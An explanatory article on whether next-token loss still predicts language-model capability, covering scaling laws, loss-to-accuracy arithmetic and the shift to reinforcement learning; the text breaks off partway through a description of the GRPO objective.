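# Does next-token loss still track AI capability under reinforcement learning and adversarial conditions?

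## What is next-token loss, and why was it used to measure capability?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Next-token loss is the standard measure of how good these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Developers train models by reducing this loss. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it as a proxy for capability, meaning how well a model does the tasks people give it, largely because loss falls along smooth curves that they can fit on small models and extend to large ones.

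Most models now go through further training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces its own attempts at a problem, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Some systems also learn by playing against opponents, or by facing attacks that people or other models design to break them. The smooth loss curves do not describe these kinds of training. To judge whether next-token loss still tracks capability under them, it helps to know what the loss measures and why people expected it to track capability.

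### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which a word took 1.4 tokens on average. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss (also called cross-entropy loss) is

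$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading everything before it.

If the model gave a token probability 0.5, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ nats, or 1 bit. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and bits are the unit for base-2 logarithms. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits, 0.125 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives zero. A text made of one token at each of the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 therefore has an average loss of 2 bits per token, or 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so it carries the same information on another scale. Here it is $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

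*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model is always given the true preceding text when it predicts a token, even where it would have generated something else. This matters a good deal for RL because the loss scores the model on text that somebody else wrote, and does not penalize it for going off course after a small slip in its own writing.

Next-token loss also depends on how long the tokens are. If two models give the same total probability to a book, but one splits the book into twice as many tokens, that model's loss per token is half as large, though it predicts the book no better. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

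### The floor under the loss

Loss can't fall to zero on real text, because such text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a corpus contains reports of coin tosses, half of them heads. When predicting the word "heads" or "tails", a model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 nats is the KL divergence between the source and the model, which is the loss added because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. KL divergence isn't symmetric. Here it is averaged over what the source produces, so a model's loss rises sharply if it gives almost no probability to something that does occur.

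The same split holds for any model and any source, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives it as an exact identity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the source} + \text{KL divergence from source to model}$$

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the KL divergence the reducible loss. Researchers can't observe the two separately on natural text because nobody knows the true probabilities. Instead, they fit a curve to the losses of many models and use the level at which it flattens as an estimate of the irreducible loss. This worked well for 8-by-8-pixel images, and Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter models were nearly perfect at modeling them. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language.

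Further gains can still matter when the loss is close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues retrained image models of increasing size to classify pictures. Classification kept improving smoothly with size even where the original prediction loss had begun to level off. They took this to suggest that the last small part of the reducible loss can hold much of the images' meaning.

### The two scaling laws

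A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other measure, from model size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). Kaplan and colleagues, who made scaling laws central to the field, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in size, in data and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so when nothing else is the bottleneck, doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. At a given size, depth and width had little effect. When the team tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books or Wikipedia, the loss differed from the loss on the training source by a roughly constant amount.

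Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the form that most people now mean by "the scaling law":

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor, an estimate of the entropy of the text. The term with $N$ is the penalty for limited network size, and the term with $D$ is the penalty for limited training data. The fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

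To test their advice, the team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is about 0.08 and its data term about 0.16, so the formula predicts a loss of $1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16$, or roughly 1.94 nats per token. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.05, and its data term larger, at 0.25, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99, less than 0.06 nats above Chinchilla's.

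These constants are less reliable than their printed precision suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the printed formula fits them badly, partly because the constants were rounded and partly because the original fitting program stopped too early. Their own fit has $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. It predicts a loss of about 1.97 nats for Chinchilla, almost the same as the original formula, but the distance from the floor $E$ shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16 nats. So the formula predicts total loss decently, but it is much less reliable for the quantity one would most like to know, which is how much a model still has left to learn.

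Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would raise both by the same factor, a bit over three. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also point to other choices, such as which parameters to count, and above all to tuning. In their experiments with small models, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, but got an accurate one when they tried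 256.

This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. Developers have also moved away from the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' results. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, that ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. A small model trained past Hoffmann's ratio is still cheaper to run than a larger one.

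*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when data is the bottleneck, loss follows a power law whose slope is set by two statistical properties of the text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is seen. The remaining uncertainty shrinks as a power of the context length (exponent $\gamma$). The second is how quickly the correlation between words weakens with distance, which also follows a power law (exponent $\beta$, unrelated to the one above). A model can only use a distant correlation once it has seen enough text to tell it from noise. More data therefore extends how far back the model can usefully look, and the reducible loss falls as the number of training tokens raised to the power $-\gamma/(2\beta)$. The team measured both exponents on a collection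 of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes matched those of models they trained from scratch.

### Why lower loss was supposed to mean more capability

The intuitive argument is that good prediction requires knowledge. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model needs some arithmetic to predict the word after "The square root of 4 is" and a fact about literature to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Since a large corpus contains nearly every kind of passage, a lower loss across it ought to reflect more knowledge of nearly every kind.

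Simple arithmetic also makes small differences in loss look important. The probability of producing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an idealised model of test scores. If the reducible loss is $L$ per token, the tokens are independent, and a correct answer needs $T$ of them, the chance of a correct answer is about $e^{-LT}$. For a 100-token answer, a reducible loss of 0.05 nats per token gives a success rate of 0.7%. Halving the loss raises it to 8%. Real answers don't fit this formula neatly. Scaling laws predict a model's average loss over a whole corpus, and its loss on one exam question may be far from that average.

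Kaplan and colleagues showed that compute predicts loss, but they left open whether lower loss would continue to bring better performance on language tasks. They warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla provided encouraging evidence that lower loss does bring better performance. It used about the same compute as Gopher, reached a lower loss, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. However, samples from the two models were about equally toxic according to an automatic classifier, despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

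This gave the standard picture, in which compute predicts loss and loss predicts capability. Later work strengthened the evidence that loss predicts capability in ordinary pretraining. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with equal loss did equally well on tasks, so long as the corpus, tokenizer and architecture stayed the same.

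### How developers train models now

Chinchilla's headline results came from a base model, which has been through only pretraining, or next-token prediction on a very large body of text. Current models then go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer continues next-token training on chosen examples of good answers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes both stages as minimizing the same cross-entropy loss on different text. RL then changes what training optimizes. In the version that matters most for reasoning, the model writes out an attempt at a problem and a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. Training then makes the attempts that pass more likely.

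The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Mellum 2's developers prefer such checks to human preferences. Using preferences at scale requires training a second model to imitate the human judges, and that model's errors can overwhelm the training signal. The developers didn't need a second model because a program could verify the answer to every problem in their set.

Real pipelines have more parts than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) sets out a fairly typical one for an open model:

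- pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens
- "mid-training" on about 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of science and reasoning
- an extension to longer documents
- SFT
- training on pairs of better and worse answers
- RL

The stages can also repeat. DeepSeek-R1, which made this kind of RL famous, went through a small round of SFT, then RL, then SFT on the RL model's best outputs, then RL again, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

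Checked answers call for a different score from loss. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of 0.87. A benchmark score averages these results over all the problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can score differently when given more attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. One model solves each of them half the time, while another always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts the first model reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5. Anyone asking whether RL has made a model more capable therefore has to specify how many attempts it gets.

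Neither number is a simple function of the loss. The probability $p$ is the total probability of all attempts the checker would accept, however they are worded, whereas next-token loss measures how well the model predicts one particular written solution.

### Three claims about loss

When people say that loss measures capability, they may mean any of three things:

- A finished model's own loss shows how capable it is.
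- A base model's loss predicts what the model will do after further training.
- Forecasts and safety rules can be built on loss.

The claim that a finished model's loss tracks its capability is easy to confuse with the claim that a base model's loss predicts its capability after RL, but one can be false while the other is true. For example, if a model is trained with RL on mathematics, its loss on a sample of web pages could rise while its mathematics improves, because the RL stage didn't reward it for predicting web pages. That would contradict the claim about finished models. The claim about base models could still hold, because the loss before RL might still be an excellent predictor of the model's mathematical ability afterwards.

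*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on a Qwen model and failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which was rich in reasoning text, so the model already tended to check and correct itself. The guide doesn't give the two models' losses, so its account can't show that loss mispredicted the outcome. It does show that something about a base model other than its size can determine whether RL works, and loss averaged over general text may or may not reflect that.

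Forecasts and rules need more than a correlation between loss and capability. A forecaster has to extend the curve to future models, often by using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A regulator needs a measure whose differences correspond to practical differences between models. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose well-funded developers increase their training budgets exponentially while others spend a constant amount, and everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to nothing if it is measured by loss, because loss has a floor that both groups approach. But the gap can last forever if it is measured by something without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete. Even a perfectly accurate scaling law for loss wouldn't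 settle which result a regulator should plan around. The first suggests that dangerous capabilities will spread widely, and the second suggests that a few rich companies will hold them.

### What the newer kinds of training change

The standard picture assumes a fixed body of text. The constants in Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas depend on the corpus and tokenizer, and so does the slope, according to Cagnetta and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues rely on loss as a guide to capability only while the pretraining data stays the same. In RL, the model writes much of its own training text, which changes as the model does. When a model trains against an opponent, the opponent changes too. No single source's entropy can then serve as the floor for the loss.

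Using next-token loss to measure capability also depends on the training objective staying the same throughout training. During pretraining, developers report the same loss that training minimizes. SFT keeps that objective but applies it to different text. RL with checked answers rewards correctness instead, so a correct solution in an unusual style earns the same reward as one that resembles the pretraining corpus.

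Finally, loss is an average over ordinary text, and adversaries break the assumption that inputs will be ordinary. Suppose a model's loss is 10 nats higher than it should be on one token in a million. Its average loss rises by 0.00001 nats, which is several thousand times smaller than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla and far too small to notice on any scaling curve. But an attacker who searches for the inputs that trigger the failure can make it happen every time.

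## How well does loss predict capability in ordinary pretraining?

Loss should measure capability best in ordinary pretraining, where the text and the objective are fixed. This makes pretraining the baseline for judging how well loss tracks capability under RL and adversarial training. Task scores follow loss closely when models are trained on the same data and less closely when they aren't, with some exceptions in mathematical reasoning.

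### From loss per token to accuracy

The formula $e^{-LT}$ for the chance of a correct answer is easiest to derive for a question with only one right answer. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens, after the correct tokens before it. The model then writes the whole answer with probability

$$p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T = e^{-(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T)} = e^{-LT}$$

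where $\ell_t = -\ln p_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $L$ is the average of these losses. With only one right continuation, the entropy is zero and all of this loss is reducible. If an answer can have several wordings, the choice between them adds to the total loss without making the answer wrong. This is why Fogelson and colleagues put only the reducible loss into the formula.

The chance of a right answer depends heavily on its length:

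| Reducible loss per token (nats) | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Halving the loss per token from 0.01 to 0.005 raises accuracy on a 100-token answer from 37% to 61%, but barely changes accuracy on a one-token answer. Accuracy on long answers can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even as loss falls smoothly. Once accuracy is high, the error rate is roughly $LT$, where $L$ is the reducible loss per token and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, so halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that this takes about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's scaling law.

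The formula assumes independence when it uses one average loss for every answer, as if each token were a separate draw with the same chance of error. Multiplying the token probabilities doesn't require this assumption, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account. Real errors cluster in some answers more than others. Suppose half the questions on a test have no reducible loss and the other half have 0.02 nats per token. The average is 0.01, from which the formula predicts 37% accuracy, but the model gets all of the first half and 14% of the second half right, or 57% overall. An uneven spread always raises average accuracy, so the formula gives a floor for accuracy as long as $L$ is the loss on the test's own answers.

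The derivation does not connect the loss on those answers to the corpus-wide loss that scaling laws predict, so whether the two move together is an empirical question.

### One curve for all sizes, with thresholds

In 2024, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens. Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for all three models, so a small model that had trained for a long time did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA, a trivia test, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description. The published results of Meta's LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, also mostly followed a single trend.

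The correlation was weakest on MMLU, at −0.80, because scores there did not improve for much of the training. The same was true of C-Eval (a Chinese exam set), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these four tasks, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose as loss fell.

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly as models improve. Some had argued that all-or-nothing scoring produces these jumps, which could easily happen with long answers, as the table suggests. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, and Du and colleagues saw the same threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability the model gave to the right choice.

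The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to one corpus and tokenizer, so it does not transfer to other model families. Thresholds also limit what loss can forecast. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the four hard tasks. Someone with only those models would have had excellent curves for eight tasks but no sign that the other four were about to improve. Models with equal loss performed equally well, but researchers needed a model past the threshold to learn what that performance would be on the hard tasks.

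### Training data moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the things that can shift the relation between loss and tasks. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots that developers save during training), they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. A shifted power law described the relation well:

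$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the general text and on the answers, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. If $\kappa$ is 1, halving the reducible loss on general text also halves it on the answers. Researchers call this kind of formula a loss-to-loss scaling law.

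The team then changed parts of the training setup and checked whether the new models still fell on the old curve. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. A different tokenizer made only a minor difference once the team measured loss per byte of text instead of per token. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, also did little, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect.

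This is strong evidence about loss on answers, which isn't the same as a test score. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, even though its loss on the answers followed the law as well as it did on other tests.

In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues gave the name "perplexity–capability correspondence" to the idea that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities when the pretraining data is fixed. They mostly assume this, but they tested it on two versions of the transformer, one that normalizes its internal signals before each processing step ("pre-norm") and one that does so afterwards ("post-norm"). On several easy tasks, the results for both versions, with models from 4 to 134 million parameters, fell on a common trend relating perplexity to performance.

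Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same data sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They also compared public models from several developers and found that models with the same average loss on test material could have different MMLU and BBH scores. Public models differ in more than their data, so we can't conclude from the second comparison alone that data is responsible, but the result is what one would expect if each data mix has its own curve relating loss to scores.

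A capability salience vector gives each token in a validation text its own weight, rather than weighting all tokens equally. The weighted average of the losses serves as a score for one ability, such as mathematics. An optimization procedure picks the weights that best reproduce known benchmark results. With 550 validation examples, the method predicted benchmark scores with a mean squared error on the order of 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. This suggests that the losses on individual tokens contain much of the relevant information, and that plain averaging discards it. The method still needs benchmark scores to set the weights, so it can't replace benchmarks.

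### Synthetic and distilled text

Developers increasingly add model-written text to pretraining, partly because good human text is limited and partly to prepare models for later RL. This is a change of data, so the correspondence offers no guarantee. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a case where loss predicts task results anyway. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and stretched a limited corpus in two ways, by repeating it and by having another model paraphrase it. They extended Hoffmann's formula to cover the extra tokens:

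$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of fresh tokens, $D'$ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and $\eta$ is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, from 0 to 1. As $D'$ grows, $\eta$ falls, which limits how much repetition and paraphrasing can add to a corpus.

When the team plotted task results against loss on held-out text, the repeated and paraphrased runs of all sizes fell on a single curve. This held for average accuracy on five tasks and for loss on the correct answers to harder tests such as GSM8K, where models this small get almost nothing right. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts capability independently of the training setting. This conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because the paraphrases restated documents already in the corpus, which is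 a very mild change of data.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing model-rephrased text with natural text can make validation loss fall much faster. It also reports that mixing in textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch led to notably higher loss on downstream domains, especially when the data budget was small. A scaling law that only counts tokens would predict the same loss for both mixtures.

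Measuring loss on several corpora helps distinguish real learning from a closer match to one validation text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured it this way for 1.1-billion-parameter models. Training on synthetic text derived from the original corpus, instead of repeating that corpus, lowered the loss from 2.855 to 2.771 on text like the training data. The loss fell even more on the Pile, an unfamiliar mixture of sources, from 2.923 to 2.772, and downstream results also improved.

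Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's outputs, could further weaken the link between loss and capability. Qin and colleagues expect their formula to cover a model's training on its own outputs, but they tested only repetition and paraphrase. Generated answers can be more predictable than human writing, so a student model might reach a low training loss on them without knowing more than a model trained on web pages. The answers may also concentrate on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, in which case the student would score higher on benchmarks than its loss on ordinary web text would predict.

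### Why only 39% of tasks scaled reliably

Even if models with equal loss have equal ability, predicting their score on a single task from the loss is hard. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law relating loss to average performance across tasks, but left predicting individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the same 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably, meaning that scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

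The 39% is best read as the share of tasks, in one well-known set of experiments, for which a simple formula could extrapolate the score from small models to large ones. Loss can still be informative about the other 61%. A sudden jump counts as irregular, but Du's thresholds are such jumps, and models of different sizes still followed the same curve through them. Some of the irregularity also depends on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean law in another, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

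### Same data, similar loss, different reasoning

Differences in task performance are harder to dismiss when the models share their training data and have nearly the same loss. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found such differences among mixture-of-experts models, an architecture now standard in leading systems. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have a great many parameters without using much more compute per token.

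Nakamura and colleagues trained models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell, but scores on GSM8K improved only up to a point and could then get worse while the loss kept falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token through more experts were better at reasoning. The team concludes that extra parameters help a model memorize, but that reasoning also needs enough data for each parameter. Reasoning performance in their experiments peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter.

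This conflicts less with the loss-to-loss results than it first appears to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models weren't mixtures of experts, and their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge. Scores on HellaSwag, the one test both teams used, tracked loss in both sets of experiments. The disagreement is about multi-step mathematics, the skill people most want to predict for models that will go through RL.

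The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, start from the fact that a corpus combines many sources, each with its own ideal setting of the model's parameters. Training minimizes the average loss over the sources. It may end up close to the ideal setting for each source, or at a compromise far from all of them, and the average loss can be the same in both cases. They work out a simplified version in which every source's loss is a bowl of the same curvature $a$, and a new task resembles the training sources. The expected loss on the new task is then

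$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of sources and $\sigma^2$ measures how widely their ideal settings are scattered. Two models can have the same $L_{\text{train}}$, and the one with the smaller scatter will do better on new tasks.

The Nexus optimizer favors update directions on which the data sources agree. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the baseline but improved accuracy by up to 15% on GSM8K, 8% on a harder mathematics test and 4% on a programming test. On text unlike the training data, its loss was 0.012 nats lower than the baseline's. Although this difference looks negligible on a scaling curve, the $e^{-LT}$ formula would multiply the chance of success by 3.3 if it applied to every token of a 100-token answer. Small differences in loss on an answer's tokens compound as the answer gets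 longer, which may be why so many of the exceptions involve reasoning.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, in very deep networks trained at one learning rate, a design called Keel did better on tasks than a pre-norm model despite slightly higher training loss. The shared trend that Lourie and colleagues found for pre-norm and post-norm models may therefore not extend to much deeper ones.

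### When lower loss makes a worse starting point

Developers also care about how well a base model learns during later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the weight decay setting with the lowest pretraining loss isn't always the best for this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step, and its usual strength is 0.1. The team pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters at various strengths, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which required written reasoning.

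In one group of billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, at 2.6088. A weight decay of 0.3 gave 2.6208, and 1.0 gave 2.7064. Yet both models with higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and the 0.3 model did best. The 1.0 model did better than the 0.1 model even though its loss was almost 0.1 nats higher, a larger gap than Hoffmann's formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

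Weight decay seems to make a model easier to adapt. Simple classifiers could more accurately identify a text's topic and sentiment from the internal signals of models trained with more weight decay. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting in the group of models where the team measured it. Han and colleagues offer these findings as possible explanations. Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but the correlations are only suggestive because each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues also think the benefits of lower loss may outweigh those of adaptability in very large or very heavily trained models.

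Outside language, pretraining loss can be a worse guide to later performance. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in text descriptions of molecules. Loss fell steadily with more training, but when they froze the models and trained only a simple predictor on top, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of EEG recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity. One model's average score after fine-tuning was 59.05% at its best checkpoint and 57.07% at the last one tested, although further pretraining had lowered the loss. The team chose the best checkpoint by its score, so part of the drop may be due to chance. Both kinds of model learn by filling in masked pieces instead of predicting the next token,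 so these results are more a warning about pretraining in general than direct evidence about language models.

### When the link holds

Loss is a good guide to the capability of base models when they were trained on the same data, have similar architectures and optimizers, and differ enough in loss to affect their scores. Small differences in loss often have no visible effect on scores. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million parameters whose losses differed by 0.017. One model did better on four of seven tasks and the other on three, and their average accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence against using loss to predict capability, because a change of 0.017 nats would alter the probability of a one-token answer by less than 2%.

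*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found much the same in models trained on altered versions of scarce text. All seven models had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but their ranking by loss differed slightly from their ranking by accuracy. The paper recommends loss as the training target and treats individual benchmark scores as too noisy for fine comparisons at that scale.

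When models are trained on different data, researchers at least need to measure every model's loss on the same validation text. Even then, the choice of text can determine which training data looks better. In the 2025 reanalysis, Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a question-answering test, to compare models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

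Even under good conditions, loss is more reliable for ranking models than for predicting their scores. To predict a score on a task, a forecaster needs results from models that have already passed the task's threshold. For long reasoning problems, those models should also be similar to the target model in number of experts, experts used per token and training data per parameter.

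## What does the loss mean once the training objective changes?

The models compared so far learned by predicting text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead, so a model can get better at answering correctly while getting worse at predicting what people write.

### How better answers can raise the loss

Suppose people who write out a solution to some problem get it right 20% of the time. A base model that matches them perfectly also succeeds 20% of the time. Treating the outcome as a single prediction, right or wrong, gives the model a loss on the human text of

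$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

This is the entropy of the text, so no model can do better. Now suppose RL raises the model's success rate to 80%. Its loss on the same human text becomes

$$-0.2\log_2 0.8 - 0.8\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

The loss is 1.2 bits higher, but the model solves the problem four times as often. A model that always succeeded would have infinite loss on text containing human mistakes, because it would assign them zero probability.

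The same arithmetic applies to whole written solutions. If RL makes every correct solution four times as likely and every incorrect one a quarter as likely, loss falls by 2 bits on each correct solution and rises by 2 bits on each incorrect one. Because 80% of the human solutions are incorrect, average loss rises by 1.2 bits per solution even though the model has improved. A developer who measured loss only on correct solutions would see the improvement. Over a 300-token solution, the average increase is less than 0.003 nats per token, a small fraction of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

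*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes the change of objective in terms of KL divergence. Let $\pi$ be the model and $\pi^*$ the ideal distribution over answers. SFT minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over answers from the ideal distribution. RL with a penalty for moving away from the initial model minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over answers the model writes. If $\pi^*$ gives two methods equal probability and the model uses only one of them, the first divergence is infinite and the second is 1 bit. Next-token loss therefore heavily penalizes a model for neglecting a good solution, while the RL objective depends only on the solutions the model writes.

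### Why the RL objective is no substitute

RL has a training objective of its own, which developers can plot as they would a loss. But its value says almost nothing about capability. A common method for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, and a checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

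$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

*AgentMath* (2025) gives the full objective, which training tries to increase. Attempt $i$ gets a score $J_i$, averaged over its $n_i$ tokens, and the objective $J$ is the average score of the group:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad J = \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}$$

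Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the attempt's $t$-th token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1.

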